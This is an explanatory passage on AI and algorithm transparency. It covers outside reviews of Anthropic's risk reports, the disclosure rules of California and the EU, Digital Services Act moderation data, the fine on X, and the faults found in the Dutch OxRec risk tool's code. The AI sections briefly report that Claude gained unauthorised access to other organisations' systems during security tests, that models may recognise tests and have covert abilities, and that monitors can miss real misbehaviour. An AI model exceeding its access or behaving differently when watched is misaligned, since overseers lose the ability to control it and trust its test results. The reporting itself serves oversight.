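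These two judgments are compatible. An engineer can agree that a dam won't burst this year because the reservoir is nearly empty, and still think poorly of the dam. The reason for the agreement matters because a model's limited ability is the part of Anthropic's case least likely to last. The report covered models as of 15 July. By the time the review came out, 14 weeks later, Anthropic had already published the system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

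The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Suppose, for example, that a developer reports that its monitor caught 95 of 100 planted test cases, but a confidential log shows that a model had been breaking a rule for a week before anyone noticed. The 95 percent figure may still be correct, but the planted cases evidently did not resemble the model's actual misbehavior. Someone who saw only the percentage would trust the monitor too much.

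In this case, the people who saw the company's confidential evidence were more worried afterward.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report, so they did not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it. It cut nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had acknowledged some of the same weaknesses in its own report, including that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

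METR had raised the second of these problems in March, in its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the results too favourable.

In May METR (2026) reviewed another section of Anthropic's previous risk report, on whether AI could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was expected to correct the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. From the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Few outside readers are better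 qualified than METR, so this case suggests that outsiders can't reliably judge a model's safety from such a report alone.

### What the law requires

Developers began much of this reporting voluntarily, but two sets of rules now cover the largest of them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on publication, while the EU relies more on a regulator that reads confidential documents.

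| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A training-data summary, and a short safety summary where one is needed |
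| What officials get | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Technical documents, full safety reports and serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks and requires the developer to follow its own published framework. It doesn't require anyone to check the report before publication. It also doesn't cover models trained with less computing power than its threshold, however capable they are.

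A company has a reason to promise little in the framework because it becomes binding. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and summarises an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding rules on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needs the flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Both men may be right, since a company can want strict rules for everyone and still keep its own binding promises modest while its rivals do the same.

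In the EU, a voluntary code of practice shows developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office can learn things from these reports that a Californian reader can't, but the public has to trust the office to read them carefully.

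Neither California's Attorney General nor the AI Office appears to have announced that a published safety report broke these rules. The closest case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. The group could compare the release with the framework only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's system card.

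The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from companies. Several signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. New York's hiring law has already shown the problems this can cause.

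### When is secrecy justified?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some things. If Anthropic published exactly what its monitors look for, a hacker could learn to avoid them, and so could a future model trained on the web. On misuse, Amodei writes that trials of whether Anthropic's models give people help with biological weapons have produced concerning results. Publishing the questions and answers from those trials would be reckless, but reporting that the results were concerning helps outsiders judge the risk.

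Trade secrets are harder to assess. In November METR published a far deeper study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but also partly about safety if one thinks, as Amodei does, that the industry is moving too fast.

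The need to keep information from rivals doesn't justify every difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Those two words would hardly have helped a rival. The public statement was accurate but misleading about how close Anthropic was to the threshold of 2.

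METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Developers can make secrecy less of a problem by letting a reviewer describe what is missing, so that readers know roughly how much evidence they can't see. In November METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For the March review, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and assessed whether the removals were reasonable. SB 53 similarly allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the developer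 must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Outside assessments can also be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents inside these companies escaping control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

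All this relies heavily on one reviewer, METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

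METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But the objection about power stands. METR can publish an unwelcome finding, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it, even with better access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, as it did in November.

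Even so, having to show records to an outsider has already improved Anthropic's own reporting. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a group of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which readers of the July announcement could not have known about. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

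## What have researchers learned from the data platforms must disclose in the EU?

METR can study Anthropic's systems only while Anthropic allows it, but researchers who study large online platforms in the EU have a legal claim to some of the data they need. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services that carry other people's content, requires platforms to report on the automated systems that remove and rank posts and choose advertisements. These duties took effect in August 2023 for the largest platforms and in February 2024 for the others.

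### What platforms have to disclose

| Disclosure | What it contains | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Why the platform removed or restricted a user's content | The user, and a public database |
| Transparency report | Totals for removals, appeals and the use of automation | The public |
| Account of the recommender system | The main factors that decide what a user sees, and how to change them | Users |
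| Advertisement notice | Who paid for an advertisement, and the main reasons it reached this user | The user who sees it |
| Advertisement library | Every advertisement until a year after it last appeared, with its sponsor and targeting | The public |
| Data access | Public posts, and internal data for vetted researchers | Researchers |

Under the Digital Services Act, only "very large" platforms and search engines (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) have to run an advertisement library and give researchers data. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

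A recommender system is the software that ranks posts and suggests new ones. Platforms describe theirs in their terms and conditions, where a user might learn that her past clicks count, but not why she was shown a particular video. X has also released recommender code, which outsiders can inspect. The duty to offer a choice is probably more useful, because a user can benefit from it without reading any explanation. Very large platforms must provide at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. The EU's data protection authorities add, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), that platforms should present the options equally and stop collecting data for profiling while the user has the unprofiled feed switched on.

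### One removed post

Suppose a woman in Lyon films an injured man at a protest and posts the video on 3 March. Software flags it as graphic violence and removes it within a minute. The platform must send her a statement of reasons that gives the facts it relied on, the rule it thinks she broke, whether it used automation, and how she can appeal. It must also send a version without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search or download. The main fields of the database entry would look like this:

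| Field | Entry for this video |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Visibility: content removed |
| Ground | Incompatible with the platform's terms |
| Category | Violence |
| Content type | Video |
| Date posted | 3 March |
| Date of restriction | 3 March |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully |

Platforms enter "yes" or "no" for "automated detection", and "not", "partially" or "fully" for "automated decision". If software had flagged the video and a moderator had then decided to remove it, the platform would have entered "yes" for detection and "not" for the decision. If another user had reported it and software had removed it, the platform would have entered "no" and "fully". "Partially" is for cases in between, and platforms disagree about which cases those are.

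The record does not include the video, so a researcher can see that software removed something violent on the day it appeared, but can't tell whether it was news footage or gore. If the platform removes 1,000 videos as violent and 200 of them are legitimate reporting, all 1,000 records could contain the same entries, so nobody can use the database to calculate how often the software is wrong. Platforms have to publish error rates for their automated systems in their transparency reports, but outsiders can't check those rates against the records. The database also doesn't record whether the woman appealed and won, or how many violent videos the software missed.

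Platforms can explain a decision in free text, but many of these explanations contain little. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. The sample is far too small to describe a database with billions of records, but the database's format has gaps that don't depend on the sample. Brandes listed ten questions that a reader would need answered to understand and challenge a decision. The format covers four fully and two in part, and omits the other four, including how to challenge the decision. The woman in Lyon should find this information in her own notice, but a researcher can't confirm from the database that the platform told her.

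### 353 million records

In the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024, platforms submitted almost 1.5 billion statements. More than two thirds came from Google Shopping, while the fashion retailer Zalando sent nine. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms.

| Platform | Statements | Most common entry on automation |
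|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 million | Automated detection, fully automated decision (92%) |
| Facebook | 79.1 million | Automated detection, partially automated decision (99%) |
| Pinterest | 60.3 million | Detection without automation, partially automated decision (98%) |
| YouTube | 19.3 million | Automated detection, decision without automation (51%) |
| Instagram | 8.1 million | Automated detection, partially automated decision (93%) |
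| Snapchat | 1.1 million | No automation (74%) |
| X | 0.5 million | No automation (100%) |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 million | Automated detection, decision without automation (64%) |

In their entries in the EU's DSA Transparency Database, TikTok reported using software for almost all of its moderation decisions, while X reported using it for none. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that several of the figures didn't match.

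X was the worst case. In a report covering 54 days, it counted about 2.05 million moderation actions and said it had automated 36.5 percent of those on content and 74.3 percent of those on accounts, or roughly 1.5 million actions in total. Yet it sent the database only 466,400 statements in 100 days and said that none involved automation. It also classed 99.8 percent of the content as "synthetic media", a category meant for material such as AI-generated images, and reported that it had acted on every item the day it appeared, which moderators could hardly have done without software.

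In its report for September 2023, TikTok stated that 45 percent of its removals, excluding advertisements, were automated. The share in the database was 95 percent. The two periods only partly overlap, but the share is unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks.

Facebook and Instagram may be using a different definition of "fully" automated. According to Meta's reports, software removes most violating content automatically, but neither platform marked any decision as "fully" automated. Meta may have chosen "partially" because its staff check the software's accuracy in general. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that choice, and they seem to be right, since a removal that no person looked at is fully automated in any ordinary sense. The difference between Facebook's zero and TikTok's 92 percent might therefore come from how each company interpreted the term.

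Some platforms did better. The two accounts Pinterest gave largely agreed. Snapchat credited several hundred reports to "trusted flaggers" before the EU had appointed any organisations to that role, but this seems to have been an honest mistake, because Snapchat ran its own programme with the same name.

Other early studies reached similar conclusions. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) found that most moderation in the database's first 60 days was automated, with X as the main exception. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) analysed a sample of 131 million statements and concluded that the database's reliance on self-reporting limits what it can reveal.

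Platforms also skipped most of the optional fields. None of the eight gave the language of the content, although they must know it to sell advertising. Researchers would need it to find out whether moderation software treats Latvian differently from English. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83 percent of its statements, but always used "other".

The form is partly to blame. Its original version had no option for recording an account as the target of a suspension, so Facebook and Instagram entered "other" for more than half of their content. Three years later, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions and found that they cover partly different subjects. Some categories also overlap so much that a platform could defend any of several choices. This overlap is visible in the published form, but the evidence for the mismatch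 with terms and conditions is weaker because it comes from an automated classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator.

So far, researchers have learned more from the database about how platforms report their moderation decisions than about how well their moderation software works. This is still useful, because platforms published only totals before 2023, and nobody could have caught X contradicting itself about automation.

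### Why am I seeing this advertisement?

Facebook explained its advertisements to users years before the DSA. A user could click "Why am I seeing this?" and read, for example, that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in football. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They bought advertisements aimed at volunteers and compared the targeting criteria they had chosen with what Facebook told the volunteers.

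The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basics such as age and location, Facebook named at most one of the traits the advertiser had selected, and it tended to name the most common one. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both diabetes and football, the explanation could therefore mention only football. A user would easily understand that explanation but wouldn't learn that she had also been targeted for an interest in diabetes, the trait most likely to bother her.

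The DSA requires platforms to explain only the "main" criteria, so they can be somewhat selective. The advertisement library is a better check because it shows more than the advertisements one person sees. A user who sees one betting advertisement can't tell that the same company has aimed forty others at people under 25, but a journalist who searches the library might find them.

Several companies have gone to court to avoid publishing this information. According to Peers, Amazon won a temporary order that delayed its duty to publish details of its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned that order. Judges also refused similar requests from the pornography sites Pornhub and XVideos.

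### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. None of the three breaches in the decision concerns the database, despite what Trujillo and colleagues had found.

One breach concerned the blue tick, which X uses to mark accounts as "verified". SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that anyone can buy this status without X meaningfully checking who they are. The Commission considered this a deceptive design that exposes users to scams. Because the tick is such an easy disclosure to understand, it is more harmful when it is wrong.

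The Commission also found that X's advertisement library was unreliable and not transparent enough for researchers and campaign groups to use, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). Searches took too long, and entries lacked basic facts such as the advertisement's content and the legal entity that paid for it.

The remaining €40 million of the fine was for X's failure to give researchers access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence in detail. Both authors work for organisations that promote data access, and X had rejected a request from Marsh's employer, AlgorithmWatch. But they rely mostly on the text of the decision.

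For the first five months that X was required to give researchers access to data, it had no defined process for assessing their applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7 percent. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X sometimes kept applicants waiting for more than a month but required them to reply to it within two weeks. It also questioned applicants on one point and then rejected them on another. The applicants wanted public posts, in a form that X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

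X also read the law narrowly. Suppose an American researcher wants to study foreign propaganda by collecting posts about elections in ten countries, four of them in the EU. X could have turned her down because she was outside the EU, because she was studying propagandists rather than X's own systems, or because some of the posts concerned other countries. The Commission rejected all three grounds. It also decided that X cannot use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping, which means collecting public posts with their own software. This could be the most useful part of the decision for researchers, because they don't have to wait for X to answer if they can scrape.

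Most of these details became public when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who regard the DSA as censorship, obtained the decision under subpoena and posted it on X in January 2026. The Commission must publish its own version but had not yet done so.

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the blue tick, and until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for the library and researcher access. It is unclear how much easier X has since made it for researchers to get data. X and its owner, Elon Musk, have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to support them. Its reasons mainly concern the EU's power over American companies and Musk's personal liability, and have little to do with whether the library worked (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X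 Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

### Cases against other platforms

In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok, like X, were in breach for making public data hard to get. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* describes procedures so burdensome that researchers often ended up with incomplete or unreliable data, which affected research on subjects such as whether children see harmful content.

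A platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. The shopping site AliExpress did this in a case that included researcher access. On the day the Commission fined X, TikTok made binding commitments about its advertisement library, including showing advertisements in full along with the targeting criteria.

Meta has settled a different part of its case. The European Commission gave the company four months to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026. This should help people like the woman in Lyon, whose statement of reasons is of little use if she can't find the appeal form. The announcement does not mention researcher access.

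### Asking for internal data

A separate procedure, open since late October 2025, lets researchers request internal data that public posts don't reveal, such as how a platform ranks posts, which ones its software flags, and what its staff found when they tested a new feature. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which orders the platform to supply the data if it approves them as "vetted researchers". Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of these decisions because most very large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

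Nobody appears to have obtained any data this way in the first year, so the procedure has produced no findings about how platforms work. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for social media data. A Commission official confirmed at the time that no researcher had access yet, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to notes on a talk by the social media researcher Katrin Weller in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

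At least one research team has been refused access to the data. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a third researcher, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The subject was highly relevant because the Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The team applied on the day the online portal opened, and its application was rejected on 19 February 2026.

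In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for platform data failed on five of seven counts. They worked full-time at universities, but the regulator rejected their proof of status because the documents were not in one of its official languages. It also asked for more detail on their independence from commercial interests, data security, the choice of data and dates, and what they would publish. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal and concluded that they should have treated it as a legal case, with help from their universities' lawyers and security staff.

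Strict checks are reasonable when the data may include private messages or reports about named people. But large universities can meet them more easily, and a journalist or campaign group without a research institution can't apply at all. Applicants must also show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate, usually without knowing what the platform holds. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data to help applicants, but in September Weller still found them highly superficial.

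## What do outsiders find when they can inspect the code or the model?

Outsiders can also learn how software behaves in practice by inspecting it directly. They have occasionally obtained a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, or a trained model that they could run. The most instructive case is the Dutch probation service's OxRec, because its method had been public for years when government inspectors examined the program and found that its calculations did not match that method.

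### How OxRec turns 13 answers into a risk

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to offend again. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), probation officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They had to complete it for every report advising a prosecutor or judge.

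The officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person's sex, age, time in detention, current offence, earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol use, drug use and mental health. Each answer has a weight, and the program adds the weights. In the score for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

Researchers at Oxford University derived the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, a method that statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how long patients would survive. A model of this kind generally turns a score into a probability as follows:

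chance of reoffending = 1 − S^(e^score)

Here S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend within the period, and e is about 2.718. Drug misuse multiplies the underlying rate of violent reoffending by e^0.4117, or about 1.5. A man with an 8 percent chance of a violent offence would have about a 12 percent chance if he also misused drugs.

OxRec gives percentages for one year and two years, and sorts the two-year figures into categories.

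| Offence within two years | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | Below 30% | 30% to 49% | 50% or more |
| Violent offence | Below 10% | 10% to 29% | 30% or more |

In the example, drug misuse moves the man from low to medium risk of violence.

Before the Dutch probation service adopted OxRec in 2018, the developers tested it on the records of 15,401 people in the Netherlands. It predicted far too much reoffending, so they reduced everyone's result by the same factor. It was also worse at telling reoffenders from others than it had been in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75 there. The developers published all this in an open-access journal, along with the weights and formulas.

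### Three faults in the program

The inspectors compared the published method with the program probation officers were using. They read the code, the functional design and the record of past versions, and found three faults that had been there since 2018.

The most serious error was that programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everybody else. The program therefore set prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high. It also treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. For this group the two mistakes cancelled out, because the formula labelled "non-prisoner" was really the one for prisoners.

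The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending. The program used 0.512 instead of 0.571. This alone makes little difference to most people, but someone whose chance of reoffending should have been exactly 50 percent would get about 48 percent and move from high risk to medium.

Publishing the formula did not reveal any of this, because the published formula was correct. A defence lawyer who knew her client's 13 answers could have done the calculation herself and seen that the percentage in the probation report was wrong, but she would have needed a reason to suspect the program's arithmetic. Probation officers were no better placed to notice, since their screens didn't show the weights. The inspectors also found that the service had too few software tests to catch the mistake.

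The inspectors found no such programming faults in three other tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Those tools add up whole points, which officers can see.

### What the 21 percent counts

To estimate the damage, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated each result twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch service had applied the tool.

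| Result of the Dutch version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the program put about 21 percent of the combinations in the wrong category. Its underestimates of the risk were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, and its overestimates by 6.2. The errors for violence were much smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less. But the inspectors found 97 published court judgments that referred to OxRec, and all of them cited the figure for general reoffending.

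The 21 percent is a share of simulated profiles, not of real people. In the simulation, a married woman of 70 with a high income and a violent record counts as much as a single man of 22 with no job, although probation officers meet many more people like him. The share among real cases could be higher if they cluster near the cut-offs, or lower if they cluster far from them.

The 21 percent also includes the effect of a deliberate and defensible decision not to score migrants as riskier, and that effect would remain after programmers had fixed every fault. The original Swedish model had 15 questions. The Dutch service dropped one about migration background, because using it would have been discriminatory, and one about severe mental illness, because the service had no data on it. Instead of retraining the model without these questions, the developers gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight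 for a migrant, since 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants, and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. The simulation counts the resulting differences as errors.

These qualifications disappeared as the number spread. In its press notice *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid wrote that the service had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The actual figure was 21 percent, and it referred to combinations of answers, not advice about real people.

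Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, said in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the inspectorate had overstated the problem. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent. He also said the faults were in the local software, which the original developers had not worked on. An average can still hide large errors, especially if overestimates and underestimates offset each other, and even a small error can move someone near a cut-off into a different category.

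Neither simulation used the real cases. The government told Parliament that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed officers' advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. That is probably true, but if the service still has the 13 answers for each person, it could run them through the correct formula and count how many people change category. This would replace the simulated 21 percent with a figure based on real cases, though it would not show who received the wrong sentence.

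### The register entry beside the report

The probation service published descriptions of OxRec in the Dutch national register on 15 December 2025, five months after its board learned of the inspectors' first findings. The table compares one of these entries, the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, with what the inspectors found.

| Subject | Register entry | Inspectors' findings |
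|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | One field is blank; another states that a data protection impact assessment "is carried out" | The service had none for its risk algorithms, although the law required one |
| Human judgement | "Always meaningful human intervention" | Officers' conclusions matched OxRec in 78% of cases, and training encouraged them to rely on it |
| Questions asked | Health, gender, age, imprisonment, previous offences, education and social environment | Also income, which may lead to discrimination |
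| Evidence | Developed on "a very large and pure dataset" and tested on Dutch data | Weights based on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009; weaker results in the Dutch test |
| Software faults | None mentioned | Three, since 2018 |

The statement about the impact assessment may be mistranslated. The English text is a machine translation, and the original may mean that an assessment was under way. That would fit the government's letter to Parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), which reports that the service had commissioned one. The service had earlier assessed its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms.

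The claim about human judgement matters most, because OxRec's legality depends on it. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling people. The inspectors thought OxRec fell outside the ban because an officer makes the final assessment and considers other information too.

The officer sees OxRec's result immediately before entering a conclusion, and the software copies the result into the report. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested they might reconsider their view when OxRec's percentage was only a point or two from the next category. Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said the tool could decide doubtful cases, while others said they could certainly depart from it.

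The 78 percent agreement does not show whether the score influences officers, because an officer and a formula that both take account of a long criminal record will often agree independently. The service could measure the influence by asking officers for a conclusion before showing them the score, then counting how many change their minds.

The entry left out the faults, which is harder to excuse. According to the government's letter, the service had repaired the swapped formulas that autumn, so it knew that years of reports contained wrong percentages. A lawyer who checked the entry in December to prepare an appeal would have read that the weights were "scientifically based".

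When the service stopped using the tool in February 2026, it changed the status of the entries from "in use" to "in development", on 11 February for two entries and on 16 February for that of the Salvation Army's probation branch. The Salvation Army's Algorithm Register entry now has no start date, and still mentions neither the pause nor the faults. A reader could easily conclude that OxRec is a new tool that no court has seen, but judges had been receiving its results for almost eight years.

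The inspectors still concluded that the service was transparent about its risk algorithms, because it disclosed its use of OxRec in every advisory report and anyone could read the method. That is a reasonable judgement about openness, but it shows that disclosing a method reveals little about a program's accuracy.

### A warning in 2020 and a pause in 2026

The published method did help one outsider find a problem. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because some districts have many residents with a migration background. The list of questions was enough for him to see this without the code.

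Dekker (2020), then the minister for legal protection, answered that the score distinguished people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity or origin. This did not address the objection, which was about indirect discrimination. The probation service defended the score by arguing that it changed the predicted chance by only 0 to 2 percent on average, which, if correct, also means that the service would have lost little by removing it.

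The inspectors returned to the issue five years later. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, which authorities may use only under strict conditions. For example, authorities must show that a question substantially improves the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The service had not done this. The inspectors did not measure whether OxRec treats people of migrant origin worse, so a discriminatory effect is strongly suspected but has not been established.

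The inspectorate had more influence than the professor, but the service still took about seven months to act. The inspectors told its board what they had found in July 2025, and the service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report became public. In a written exchange between an MP and the responsible minister, the government explained that officers first needed new working arrangements (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 more times in those seven months, although the repair in the autumn should have made the later results more accurate.

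The repair needs checking. If programmers corrected the swapped formulas but left the six-month rule alone, the software would have started applying the wrong formula to people with short detentions. In its letter, the government mentions several changes but specifies only the swap. It promises to check the software fully before OxRec returns to use.

During the pause, officers make their own structured assessment and may ask a colleague to review it. The pause removes a faulty number from court reports, but it may not improve the advice. The service cites research that officers judge risk more accurately with a tool than without one. Nobody has yet compared the advice from before and after the pause.

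The inspectors and the service also disagree about whether OxRec is AI, which will affect how much the service has to disclose in future. The inspectors regard OxRec as a high-risk AI system, which would bring it under the AI Act's documentation and accuracy rules from August 2030. The service says it is not AI, because it doesn't keep learning. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) agrees with the inspectors that a system need not keep learning to count as AI. But it notes that in classical statistics people choose the structure of the model and the computer only calculates the weights, so the boundary remains unclear.

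### BOSCO and the Spanish Supreme Court

OxRec's inspectors had official access, but Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, had to sue for it. In 2018 Civio asked the government for the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had built an online tool to help people apply for the discount and had begun to suspect that BOSCO was rejecting eligible applicants.

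Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release BOSCO's technical specification and test results, but not the code. Civio compared these documents with the law and concluded that the program wrongly turned down some applicants, including some widows with pensions and some large families.

This worked because BOSCO applies legal rules instead of making predictions. The law sets out who should get the discount, so an outsider can look for a case where the specification produces a different result. OxRec's score for an individual can't be checked this way, because someone with a 40 percent risk may or may not reoffend.

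But a specification describes the program that officials ordered. Outsiders need the code, or a thorough set of tests, to establish whether the programmers built it correctly, and OxRec's faults arose at the programming stage. Civio therefore continued its case. Two lower courts accepted arguments about intellectual property and security and ruled against it, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code.

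The judges reasoned that citizens need to be able to check automated decisions about their rights, and that the state's intellectual property does not automatically outweigh this need. The ruling matters beyond electricity bills, since other Spanish authorities can no longer refuse a request just because they own the software. But it came seven years after the request, far too late for a household that needs help with this winter's heating.

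### Running Rotterdam's fraud model

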